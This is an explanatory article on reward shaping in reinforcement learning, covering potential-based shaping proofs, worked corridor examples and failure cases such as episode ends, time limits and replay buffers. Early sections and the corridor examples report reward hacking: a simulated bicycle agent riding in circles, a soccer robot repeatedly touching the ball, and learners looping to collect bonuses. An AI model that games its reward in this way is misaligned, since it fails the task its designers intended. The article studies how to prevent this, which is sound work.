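# Reward Shaping: Faster Learning Without Changing the Task

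## The native task, added rewards and the two demands on them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In reward shaping, a designer adds extra rewards to a task during training so that the learner gets useful feedback sooner. The extra rewards can also change which behaviour is best, and the learner may then become very good at the wrong thing. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, calls shaping "powerful but precarious", and much of the theory is about how to keep its benefits while avoiding this risk.

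### Learning from rewards

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, a reward for each move from one state to the next, and the probability that each action in a given state leads to each next state. "Markov" means that the best choice depends only on the present state, not on how the learner got there. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. At first the learner knows neither the rewards nor the effects of its actions, so it has to find a good policy by trying things.

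A good policy has a high expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards along a course of action, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Discounting is useful because it keeps the sum finite when a task can go on forever and favours policies that reach their goals quickly (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). γ can also be read as the chance that the task continues after each step, so with γ = 0.9 the task is expected to last about ten steps.

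Many learning methods work by estimating Q-values. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards; Q* is the same quantity when the policy afterwards is the best one. Anyone who knows Q* can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning, a common way to estimate it, makes a small correction after every step. If action a took the learner from s to s′ and brought reward r, the correction is

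Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. The estimate for a move thus shifts towards the reward that the move just brought, plus the discounted value of the best-looking move from the new state.

This works slowly when the reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, as in backgammon with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The learner has nothing to learn from until it stumbles on a reward, and Wiewiora points out that a learner whose Q-values start too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach a goal even once. After getting a reward, the learner still has to work out which of its many earlier decisions deserve credit. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, considers this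 temporal credit assignment problem perhaps the biggest challenge in the field. The number of states and rewards that can come between a decision and its consequence can grow exponentially with the delay.

### From the lever to the shaped task

The word "shaping" comes from psychology. An animal in a Skinner box can learn to press a lever for food, but it may take a long time to first press the lever by accident. A trainer can speed up the learning by feeding the animal when it approaches the lever. Each step towards the target behaviour then has its own reward, so the animal no longer has to connect a single meal with everything it did beforehand.

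Laud applies this to reinforcement learning as a way to pass on prior knowledge. A person looking for a room in an unfamiliar building knows what elevators do and how room numbers relate to location. A program given the same problem typically gets its coordinates and little else. The designer could add to the task description, but most additions would be irrelevant. Laud instead leaves the description alone and puts the knowledge into the rewards.

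Reward shaping starts with a native task M, an MDP with reward function R, and replaces R with R + F to produce the shaped task M′. The shaping reward F assigns a number to each transition (the state, the action and the next state). The states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and starting states stay the same, so any ordinary learning algorithm can run on M′ as if it were a separate problem. This is convenient, but it also causes trouble, because the algorithm maximises the sum of the two rewards and nothing in that sum distinguishes the real objective from the hint.

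In the classic example of what can go wrong, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle while steering it to a goal, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest. Circles of a certain radius are also physically very stable on a bicycle, so circling solved the balancing problem too.

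Laud's account of the lever includes a penalty for actions that do nothing or lead away. This bonus had no such penalty. A soccer robot had a similar problem. According to the list *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded their robot for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. Murphy explains that a player can collect such a reward by repeatedly touching and releasing the ball instead of trying to win.

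These cases resemble reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. In the usual discussion of reward hacking, the designers have misdescribed the task itself. Here the native reward may be correct, and the added rewards introduce the mistake. That makes the problem look easier to solve, since a designer who already has a correct reward only needs to avoid distorting it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known shaping "bugs" to added rewards that are not potential-based. A potential-based reward is the discounted change in a number assigned to each state.

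### A corridor with a bonus

The bicycle's problem also arises in a task small enough to solve by hand. A corridor has four states in a row, numbered 0 to 3. The learner starts at 0 and can step left or right, but stepping left at 0 leaves it where it is. The task ends when the learner reaches the goal, state 3. Entering the goal brings a reward of 1, every other move brings 0, and γ = 0.9.

Going straight to the goal takes three steps, with the reward on the third, so the highest possible return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Murphy uses a nearly identical example to show that discounting matters even in a task this simple. With γ = 1, every move has the same value because the learner can always reach the goal later, so the Q-values don't indicate which way to go. With γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value.

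An untrained learner that picks left and right at random needs 12 steps on average to reach the goal in this corridor, and would need 10,100 if the goal were 100 steps away. It also learns very little from its first success, because a Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero changes only one of them on that trip, the value of stepping right from 2. The information spreads back towards the start only on later trips.

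Now add a shaping reward of 0.5 for every step to the right. The very first step right from any state brings a reward, so the learner has something to go on immediately. The return for going straight to the goal rises to

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × (0.5 + 1) ≈ 2.17.

But the learner can do better by never arriving. Suppose it walks to 2, steps back to 1, steps forward to 2 again, and continues like this forever. It collects the bonus on its first two steps and on every second step after that:

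0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.87.

In the shaped task this is the best possible policy. In the native task its return is zero, and no policy does worse. The optimal Q-values show where things go wrong:

| State | Native task: right | Native task: left | With bonus: right | With bonus: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 2.87 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 2.63 | 2.58 |
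| 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 2.37 |

The bonus leaves the best action unchanged in states 0 and 1 but reverses it in state 2, one step from the goal, so the learner never reaches it.

Going straight to the goal remains optimal until the bonus exceeds about 0.27, after which never finishing is optimal. To see why, call the bonus b and consider the learner at state 2. If it finishes, it gets 1 + b and the task ends. If it steps back and forth forever, it gets nothing now, b one step later, and b again on every second step after that, for a discounted total of 0.9b / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74b. Looping forever is better than finishing when 4.74b exceeds 1 + b, which means b is above 1 / 3.74. Going back and forth a few times before finishing is never the best plan, because if one lap is worth the delay, so is the next.

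Keeping the bonus small works in the corridor, but how small it must be depends on the discount factor. For a general γ, the same calculation gives a threshold of (1 − γ²) / (γ² + γ − 1). This is about 0.02 at γ = 0.99, a common setting in practice, and it shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, because a learner with a higher γ gives more weight to the endless later bonuses. The threshold also scales with the reward at the goal, and in a less transparent task the designer may have no way of calculating it.

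Such loops also occur outside corridors. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) proves that if a bonus rewards increases in some measure of progress and ignores decreases, every closed cycle on which the measure varies yields a positive total bonus, equal to half the sum of the absolute changes along the cycle. In one of the paper's navigation tasks, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns. With γ = 0.99, repeating that cycle forever yields a discounted return of about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal.

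### Faithfulness and speed

Laud says successful shaping should make the task easier to learn and preserve the native task's optimal policy. The first demand is speed, meaning that the learner should reach good behaviour with less experience than it would need with the native reward alone. The second can be called faithfulness, and a shaping reward is faithful if any policy that is optimal with it is also optimal without it. Most of the theorems establish policy invariance, a slightly stronger property that requires the shaped and native tasks to have exactly the same optimal policies.

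The bonus of 0.5 can speed up learning and still change the task. Because it immediately rewards steps in the right direction, a learner may well find the goal early and walk straight to it for a while, so shaping looks successful at first. But once the learner values the straight route correctly, finishing from state 2 is worth 1.5, while stepping back once and then finishing is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5), or about 1.67. With enough exploration, the learner will discover this and abandon the straight route, which was already the optimal policy for the original task. Ending training before then would have kept that policy.

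It's just as easy for a shaping reward to be faithful without being fast. A reward of zero everywhere is faithful and does nothing. A worse case is a bonus of 0.05 for every left move, including the one at state 0 that goes nowhere. A learner that moved left forever would collect a return of 0.5, which is less than the 0.81 for going to the goal, and moving right remains the best action in all three states, so the reward is faithful. But every reward the learner receives before it first reaches the goal comes from moving left, and a learner that mostly follows its current estimates could stay at the start for a very long time.

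Faithfulness therefore depends only on the best policies of two MDPs, so a proof can settle it for every learning algorithm. Speed depends on the algorithm, its initial estimates and how it explores. Laud's theory of speed rests on the reward horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead a learner must look before the rewards rank its actions correctly. He proves his results for a particular algorithm built to exploit this horizon. For other learners, the evidence mostly has to come from training them with and without the shaping reward and comparing how much experience they need in each case.

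Faithfulness is also a limited assurance, because real learners rarely reach the exact optimum. If the corridor's bonus is 0.26, just under the threshold, going straight to the goal returns about 1.51 and looping forever returns about 1.49. The shaping reward is faithful, but a learner within two percent of the best shaped return may still be looping, with a native return of zero.

How a learner behaves during training can also matter in itself. Khabibullaev and Dandekar stress that an unchanged optimal policy does not keep a learner out of dangerous states while it is still learning. A faithful reward for a bicycle rider would ensure that the best policy reaches the goal, but the rider could still fall off any number of times while learning it.

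## Why a difference of potentials leaves the best behaviour unchanged

The corridor's bonus failed because it paid for every step to the right and took nothing back for steps to the left. Potential-based shaping removes this flaw by attaching numbers to states instead of moves. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), usually an estimate of how promising the state is, and the learner receives

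F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. A learner that moves to a much more promising state gains reward, and if it goes back it has to repay what it gained. The designer is free to choose the potentials, and even badly wrong ones leave the optimal policies as they were.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues proved that if F has this form, every optimal policy of the shaped task is also optimal in the native task, and vice versa. This holds for any native reward and any transition probabilities, so a designer can rely on it without knowing how the environment works. The argument below assumes that γ is less than 1 and that the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the potential of its final state must also be zero.

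Follow a learner through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁). The second bracket, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last one. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and after T steps it leaves only

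γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the first term vanishes. If the task ends at step T, the first term is zero because the final state has a potential of zero. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀).

This total does not depend on the route, and the learner does not choose where it starts, so shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy. This also holds in a random environment, because every possible route has the same shaping total and so the average does too. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, trace the name "potential" to physics, where the energy needed to move against a force such as gravity can depend only on the start and end of a path.

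The result carries over to Q-values. Suppose the learner is in state s, takes action a and then follows some policy. The route now starts at s, so the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s) whichever action it takes. This is true for every later policy, including the best one, so

Q*shaped(s,a) = Q*native(s,a) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so subtracting it from each action's Q-value doesn't change how the actions rank. The best action in the native task is therefore still the best in the shaped task.

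Ng and colleagues reach the same equation by looking at a single step. Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it: Q*(s,a) is the expected value of R + γ max Q*(s′,a′). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)) ],

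where E stands for the expected value over the possible next states. This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. With γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal Q-function of the shaped task.

The same subtraction applies to suboptimal policies. Shaping changes the value of every policy in state s by −Φ(s), so the differences between policies stay the same. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.05 short of the best native return. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping preserves the ordering of all policies by their returns, not just which ones are best.

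This improves on the corridor's bonus of 0.26, under which a learner within two percent of the best shaped return could still be looping. But the guarantee applies to absolute differences in return, so percentages can still mislead. If the corridor's starting state had a potential of −100, going straight to the goal would return 100.81 in the shaped task and looping forever would return 100. The looping policy would be within one percent of the best shaped return but earn nothing in the native task.

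### The corridor with potentials

Let the corridor's states 0, 1 and 2 have potentials 0, 1 and 2, and let the goal have potential 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are:

| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| 2 to the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 |
| 1 back to 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| left at 0 | 0 |

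It may look perverse to charge the learner 2 for reaching the goal. The charge recovers what the learner earned on the way there:

0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (−2) = 0.

Going straight to the goal therefore still returns 0.81. The policy of stepping back and forth between 1 and 2 forever, which was optimal with the bonus of 0.5, now has a return of zero in both tasks. The learner still gets an immediate reward for its first step in the right direction, just as it did with the bonus. The optimal Q-values show the effect of the subtraction:

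| State | Native task: right | Native task: left | With potentials: right | With potentials: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −1.19 |

The values in state 1 have fallen by 1 and those in state 2 by 2, and going right is still best everywhere.

Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, notes that people sometimes leave the discount factor out of the formula in practice and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the corridor, this again makes the learner better off never finishing. A step from 1 to 2 earns 1 and the step back loses 1, but the loss comes later and so counts for less. Going straight to the goal returns 1 + 0.9 − 1.62 + 0.81 = 1.09, while going to 2 and then stepping back and forth forever returns 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 − …, or about 1.47.

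### What loops earn

Without discounting (γ = 1), the shaping rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. People often explain potential-based shaping this way, and Parr uses it as the intuition for the undiscounted case. With discounting, the sum for a loop of n steps that starts and ends in s telescopes to (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is usually not zero.

In the corridor, the shaping rewards around a loop from the start add up to zero after discounting, because the start has a potential of zero. Stepping from 0 to 1 gives 0.9, and stepping back gives −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. But a loop from 1 to 2 and back to 1 adds up to 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19.

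When potentials are negative, a learner can receive a positive shaping reward for going around a loop. If a state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.9, a learner that stays there receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step. Müller and Kudenko show that small steps backward can also bring a positive reward. For example, moving from a potential of −10 to one of −11 gives 0.9 × (−11) + 10 = 0.1.

The learner gains nothing by exploiting this, even though it looks like the bicycle's mistake. If it stands still forever, it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it steps straight to a goal with potential zero, it collects 10 at once. Any other route also has a discounted total of 10, so looping only spreads the same sum over more steps. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual steps around a loop may earn shaping reward,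 but no policy can raise its return by looping.

During training, a learner receives the reward of 1 for standing still before it has learned what the alternatives are worth, so a poor choice of potentials can delay its learning for some time.

### Why no other form is always safe

Conversely, if a shaping reward F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some native reward, no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the native task. A designer who wants the shaped task's optimal policies to remain optimal in every possible native task must therefore use a difference of potentials.

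The idea of the proof is to build a task around whatever flaw F has. Suppose two routes start in the same state, and the discounted total of F is 5 along one and 3 along the other. In the simplest case, the routes part at the first step and never meet again. Let the learner's only decision be which route to follow, and let the native reward be 1 for choosing the route with the lower shaping total and 0 otherwise. That route is then best in the native task, with a return of 1 against 0. In the shaped task it returns 4 and the other route returns 5, so the optimum has changed. The same construction works for any difference, however small, because the native reward can always be set to half of it.

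So if F is safe in every task, all routes from a given state must have the same shaping total. Call this total −Φ(s). A route from s begins with a move to some state s′ and continues with a route from s′, whose total is −Φ(s′). Therefore

−Φ(s) = F(s,a,s′) − γΦ(s′),

and rearranging gives F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Jenner and colleagues use this construction to show that any shaping reward with equal totals along all routes comes from a potential.

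A complete proof must show that a single environment can contain both routes. The routes might conflict by using the same action in the same state to reach different places. The 1999 proof avoids such conflicts by assuming that any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers often know more than this about the environment. For example, the designer of a grid-world task, in which the learner moves between the squares of a grid, may not know where the walls are but does know that the learner can't jump across the grid. In principle, that knowledge could have made other shaping rewards safe.

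Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping is usually still the only additive form that is safe in all the environments the designer considers possible. Their proof requires only that, whenever two different next states are possible from a state, two different actions could lead to them.

Their work also gives a quick way to detect an unsafe bonus. If a bonus comes from a potential, its discounted total is the same for any two routes of two steps each that share a start and an end. In the corridor, a learner at 0 can step right and come back, or push left twice and stay where it is. The bonus of 0.5 for right moves gives 0.5 for the first route and nothing for the second, so no potential could produce it.

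A bonus that isn't a difference of potentials can still be harmless in a particular task. A bonus of 0.2 for right moves also fails the two-route test, but it is below the corridor's threshold of about 0.27, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. If the reward at the goal drops from 1 to 0.5, the threshold halves and the bonus becomes harmful. Adding a second copy of the native reward doubles the return of every policy, so it can't change their order. That copy is generally not a difference of potentials, though, and the same extra reward could be harmful in a task with a different goal.

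Once the transition probabilities and the native reward are fixed, shaping rewards other than differences of potentials may also be safe, as the course notes *Inverse RL* point out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Checking whether a bonus belongs to this larger set can require knowing a good deal about the solution the learner is supposed to find, whereas a difference of potentials needs no such check.

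According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a result similar to the first half of Ng and colleagues' 1999 result in 1975, under the name "transformation method", and also described changes to the transition probabilities that preserve the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues established the first half again and added the converse.

### The first experiments

A designer can choose any potential under the theorem, but the theorem doesn't show that a particular one will help. Ng and colleagues tested several in a square grid world, where the learner starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Each attempt to move north, south, east or west succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the learner in a random direction. Every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the best policy is the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps on average.

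Without discounting, the theorem also assumes that the learner eventually reaches the end of the task under every policy. The random slips ensure this here, since even a learner that always heads away from the goal will eventually reach it by chance.

For the potential, Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate of the best possible value of each state. A learner that heads for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, because the random moves roughly cancel out. From a distance of d squares, counted along the rows and columns, it therefore needs about d / 0.8 steps, and each step costs 1. This gives the potential

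Φ₀(s) = −d / 0.8.

For instance, the potential ten squares from the goal is −12.5. The experiment compared learning with this potential, with half of it, and with no shaping.

Such a potential might help by making the reward for each step depend on its direction. Without shaping, every step has a reward of −1 whichever way the learner goes, so a single step carries no information about direction. With Φ₀, each square of progress adds 1.25 to the reward. Away from the edges of the grid, trying to move towards the goal has an expected reward of −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0, and trying to move away from it has an expected reward of −2. With half the potential, the expected rewards are −0.5 and −1.5. The smaller potential underestimates the distances by a factor of two, but it still favours the same moves.

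In a second experiment, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included which flags it had already picked up, since the right direction depends on that. Distance to the goal would be a poor guide here, because the next flag may lie the other way. Ng and colleagues used the potential

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5,

where n is the number of subgoals the learner has reached and t is an estimate of how many steps it takes to reach the goal directly. The formula divides the task into five equal stages and treats the learner as if it were always halfway through its present one. For a fixed t, the potential is −0.9t at the start and −0.7t after the first flag, and every further flag raises it by another 0.2t. Between flags it stays constant, so the learner gets a shaping reward only when it picks one up or reaches the goal. They also tested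 a more finely tuned estimate, and again compared both with learning without shaping.

Ng and colleagues concluded that thinking in terms of potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards. They based both of their potentials on simple estimates of how much work remained, which they could make without first solving the task.

### The potential as an initial guess

Wiewiora found a simpler description of what these rewards do inside a learner. His proof compares two Q-learners. One starts with Q-values Q₀(s,a) and receives potential-based shaping rewards in addition to the native reward. The other starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives only the native reward. He assumes that both go through the same states, actions and native rewards in the same order.

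Write Δ(s,a) for the total change that learning has made to an estimate so far. The shaped learner's next correction, before multiplication by the learning rate, is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′,a′) + Δ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − Δ(s,a).

For the unshaped learner it is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s,a).

In the second expression, Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so we can move it outside the maximum, where it becomes γΦ(s′). The two corrections are then identical. At the start, neither learner has changed anything, so Δ is zero for both. Because each correction is the same for both learners, their changes stay equal, and the two tables of Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s).

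This difference has no effect on behaviour if the learner chooses its actions by comparing Q-values within a state. A greedy learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, and adding the same number to every Q-value in the state doesn't change which is highest. An ε-greedy learner does the same most of the time but picks a random action with a small probability ε. Boltzmann exploration chooses actions with higher Q-values more often, with probabilities that depend only on the differences between Q-values. Under any of these rules, the two learners have the same probabilities for their next action.

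Wiewiora wrote out the proof for Q-learning and stated that it extends to other methods that learn from the difference between successive estimates. One is Sarsa, which uses the value of the action the learner takes next instead of the action with the highest estimated value. The result also covers versions with eligibility traces, which spread each correction back over recently visited states.

Suppose an unshaped learner in the corridor uses the potentials as its initial guesses, so it values both actions at 0 in state 0, at 1 in state 1 and at 2 in state 2. On its first trip straight to the goal, it makes corrections of 0.9, 0.8 and −1. A shaped learner whose initial guesses are all zero makes the same three corrections.

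The last one is negative because the guess was too high. The potential of state 2 is 2, but finishing from there is worth only 1. If the learning rate is 0.5, the unshaped learner's estimate for the last step drops to 1.5, while its estimate for stepping back, which it hasn't tried, is still 2. So on its second trip, a greedy learner turns around one step from the goal. It does this three times before finishing, so it takes nine steps instead of three. The shaped learner does exactly the same. Both will eventually correct the guess, but until then it slows them down.

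This equivalence makes policy invariance less surprising. A Q-learner that keeps trying every action in every state, with a suitably decreasing learning rate, converges to the same values whatever its initial values. A potential changes those initial values, which can speed up or slow down learning, but the effect gradually disappears with experience. The equivalence also means that a designer with a small, discrete task can skip the shaping rewards and initialise the Q-table with the potentials, as Wiewiora recommends.

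The equivalence also explains how a shaping reward that preserves the best behaviour can still slow learning. A low potential can cause the same exponentially long search for the goal as Q-values that start too low. Q-values that start too high, or a potential with the same effect, avoid this in deterministic environments, because when an action turns out worse than estimated, its value falls and untried actions look better by comparison. Wiewiora notes that the time needed to find the goal is then polynomial in the number of states and actions.

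Learning depends on the sum of the potential and the initial Q-values, and Müller and Kudenko show how sensitive it can be to this sum. They used a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal, and took the best possible value of each state as the potential. This gives every optimal action a shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one. Even with such an informative potential, learners whose Q-values all started at 1 or at −1 did not settle on a good policy within 100,000 training steps.

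A learner whose value estimates start at 1 has to try every action, possibly several times, before the bad ones look worse than the good ones. One that starts at −1 tends to stick with whichever action it tried first, because even a mediocre action turns out better than expected. Learners that started at zero improved quickly but took much longer to become stable, since an optimal action and an untried one both had a value of zero. Lowering the starting value by only 0.01 solved this problem. All four cases had the same potential and the same guarantee that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

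*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions of Wiewiora's result as unrealistically strict because it assumes that both learners see the same sequence of experiences. This criticism seems too harsh for learners that use a table and one of the exploration rules above, because two learners with the same action probabilities at every step are equally likely to go through any given sequence.

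The stronger objection concerns learners without a table. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, for arbitrary learning rules, or for exploration rules that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values. A neural network has no separate entry for each state in which to store an initial value, and correcting one state's value also changes the values of others. Müller and Kudenko add that setting the initial values can be difficult in such systems. Shaping rewards are easier to use there because the designer only has to compute Φ for the two states of each transition, without changing the network.

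## Where the guarantee fails and how it has been extended

The learner gains a state's potential when it arrives there and loses the same amount when it leaves. The proof that potentials are safe depends on these two amounts cancelling. The guarantee fails when an arrival has no matching departure or when the amounts differ. This happens easily in practice because training programs cut runs short, revise potentials and reuse old experience.

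### The last state of an episode

An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. The learner never leaves the state in which its episode ends, so it never repays that state's potential. If it stops in s_T after T steps, the telescoping sum from the proof leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The second term is the same for every policy, but the first depends on where the learner finishes and how long it takes.

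In the corridor, suppose the start has a potential of 0 and the goal has a potential of −2. Going straight to the goal now returns 0.81 + 0.9³ × (−2), or about −0.65, while never finishing still returns 0. Arriving later reduces the loss but never eliminates it, so the learner does best by avoiding the goal.

The same potential would be harmless if the task carried on after the goal. A learner that stayed there forever would receive 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 on every further step. Discounted to the moment of arrival, these rewards total 2, which cancels the −2 exactly. If the program ends the episode at the goal, the learner never receives them.

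When a task can end in several places, shaping can also send the learner to the wrong one. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One has a native reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a native reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of zero, the learner receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first goal and 1,000γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the second goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

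Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends restores the guarantee. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem back by one step, because the sum then ends in γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}), the discounted potential of the second-to-last state. With a potential of zero at the end, the shaping reward on the last step is minus the potential of the state before it, like the penalty of 2 in the earlier version of the corridor. If the other potentials are negative, this shaping reward is positive even when the episode ends in the learner's death, which can mislead the learner during training.

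Without discounting, the guarantee holds if all the goals have the same potential and the learner always reaches one of them eventually, because the leftover term is then the same constant for every policy. With discounting, this isn't enough, because the constant counts for less the later the learner arrives. This is why the guarantee fails in the corridor even though it has only one goal.

In algorithms like R-max, the leftover term is the only part of shaping that affects exploration. R-max builds a model of its environment and plans with it. It treats every state it hasn't sampled often enough as a terminal state with the highest possible value, which leads it to explore those states. Shaping changes where R-max explores if the more promising unknown states have higher potentials, but not if all unknown states have a potential of zero, however informative the other potentials are. Grześ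 proves that R-max remains optimistic enough to explore properly if no unknown state has a negative potential and every known terminal state has a potential of zero. Earlier work had required that the potential never underestimate a state's true value, a stricter condition that he traces to an error in a derivation.

### Time limits

Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the learner is in. The shaping rewards then leave a term γᵀΦ(s_T) in the return, and the learner can influence the final state s_T.

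Suppose the corridor keeps its earlier potentials of 0, 1 and 2, and 0 at the goal, but each episode stops after four steps. A learner that goes to 2, steps back to 1 and returns to 2 on the fourth step has a residue of 0.9⁴ × 2, or about 1.31. Going straight to the goal returns only 0.81, so hovering beside the goal is better. The residue shrinks as the limit gets longer, but slowly when γ is high. At γ = 0.99, hovering is better for any limit from 3 to 70 steps.

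Grześ's rule also fixes this case, because it treats the state where an episode stops as terminal for that episode, even if other episodes pass through it. On the fourth step, the learner receives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 for moving from state 1 to state 2, instead of the usual 0.8, and its shaping rewards add up to zero. State 2 keeps its potential of 2 in the middle of an episode.

Setting the potential to zero at the time limit assumes that the learner also treats the limit as the end of the task. Some learners instead treat it as an interruption and add an estimate of the last state's value. In the shaped task, an accurate estimate already includes −Φ(s_T), which cancels the residue, so setting the potential to zero would introduce an error.

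### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials as training goes on and better information comes in. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this can be safe. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, give their formula as

F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t),

where t is the time at which the learner leaves s and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′.

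Each state's potential must be evaluated at the time the learner arrives there. When the learner reaches s′ at time t′, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′,t′). The next step starts from the same state at the same time, so its shaping reward subtracts Φ(s′,t′), and the two terms cancel as before. The potentials of all other states can change in the meantime. But if the program revises the potential of s′ between the two evaluations, the terms no longer cancel fully. The remainder depends on which state the learner is in, and therefore on what it has done.

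Devlin and Kudenko's proof doesn't cover episodic tasks, as Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping*. Grześ's analysis covers them, because his rule works equally well when the potentials change. Wiewiora described how setting the initial Q-values can replace shaping rewards based on fixed potentials. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that this isn't possible with changing potentials, because the initial values would have to reflect future changes.

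Evaluating each state's potential at the time the agent reaches it is not enough when the learner reuses old experience. Many deep reinforcement learning programs store past transitions in a replay buffer and keep training on random samples from it. If the program stores the shaping rewards too, the buffer contains rewards from different versions of the potential. Each reward was correct when the learner received it, but the learner now combines these rewards in ways that never occurred.

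Suppose the program raises the potential of the corridor's state 2 from 2 to 4 halfway through training. The buffer contains a recent step from 1 to 2, with a shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, and an old step from 2 back to 1, with a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. For a learner that trains on both, one lap from 1 to 2 and back is worth 2.6 − 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.61, and repeating the lap forever is worth about 8.5. If the step from 2 to the goal is also old, its shaping reward is −2, and finishing from state 1 is worth only 2.6 + 0.9 × (1 − 2) = 1.7. The learner should therefore loop forever, just as it did with the bonus of 0.5.

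The program can avoid this by storing only the native rewards and computing both potentials afresh whenever it samples a transition, so that all the transitions in a sample share one potential. But the learner's existing estimates still reflect the old potential. It corrects them one action at a time, so comparisons between actions with new and old estimates may be wrong for a while. If the potential keeps changing, this problem never fully goes away. Bahrpeyma notes that existing theory gives limited guidance on how changing shaping rewards interact with replay and neural networks.

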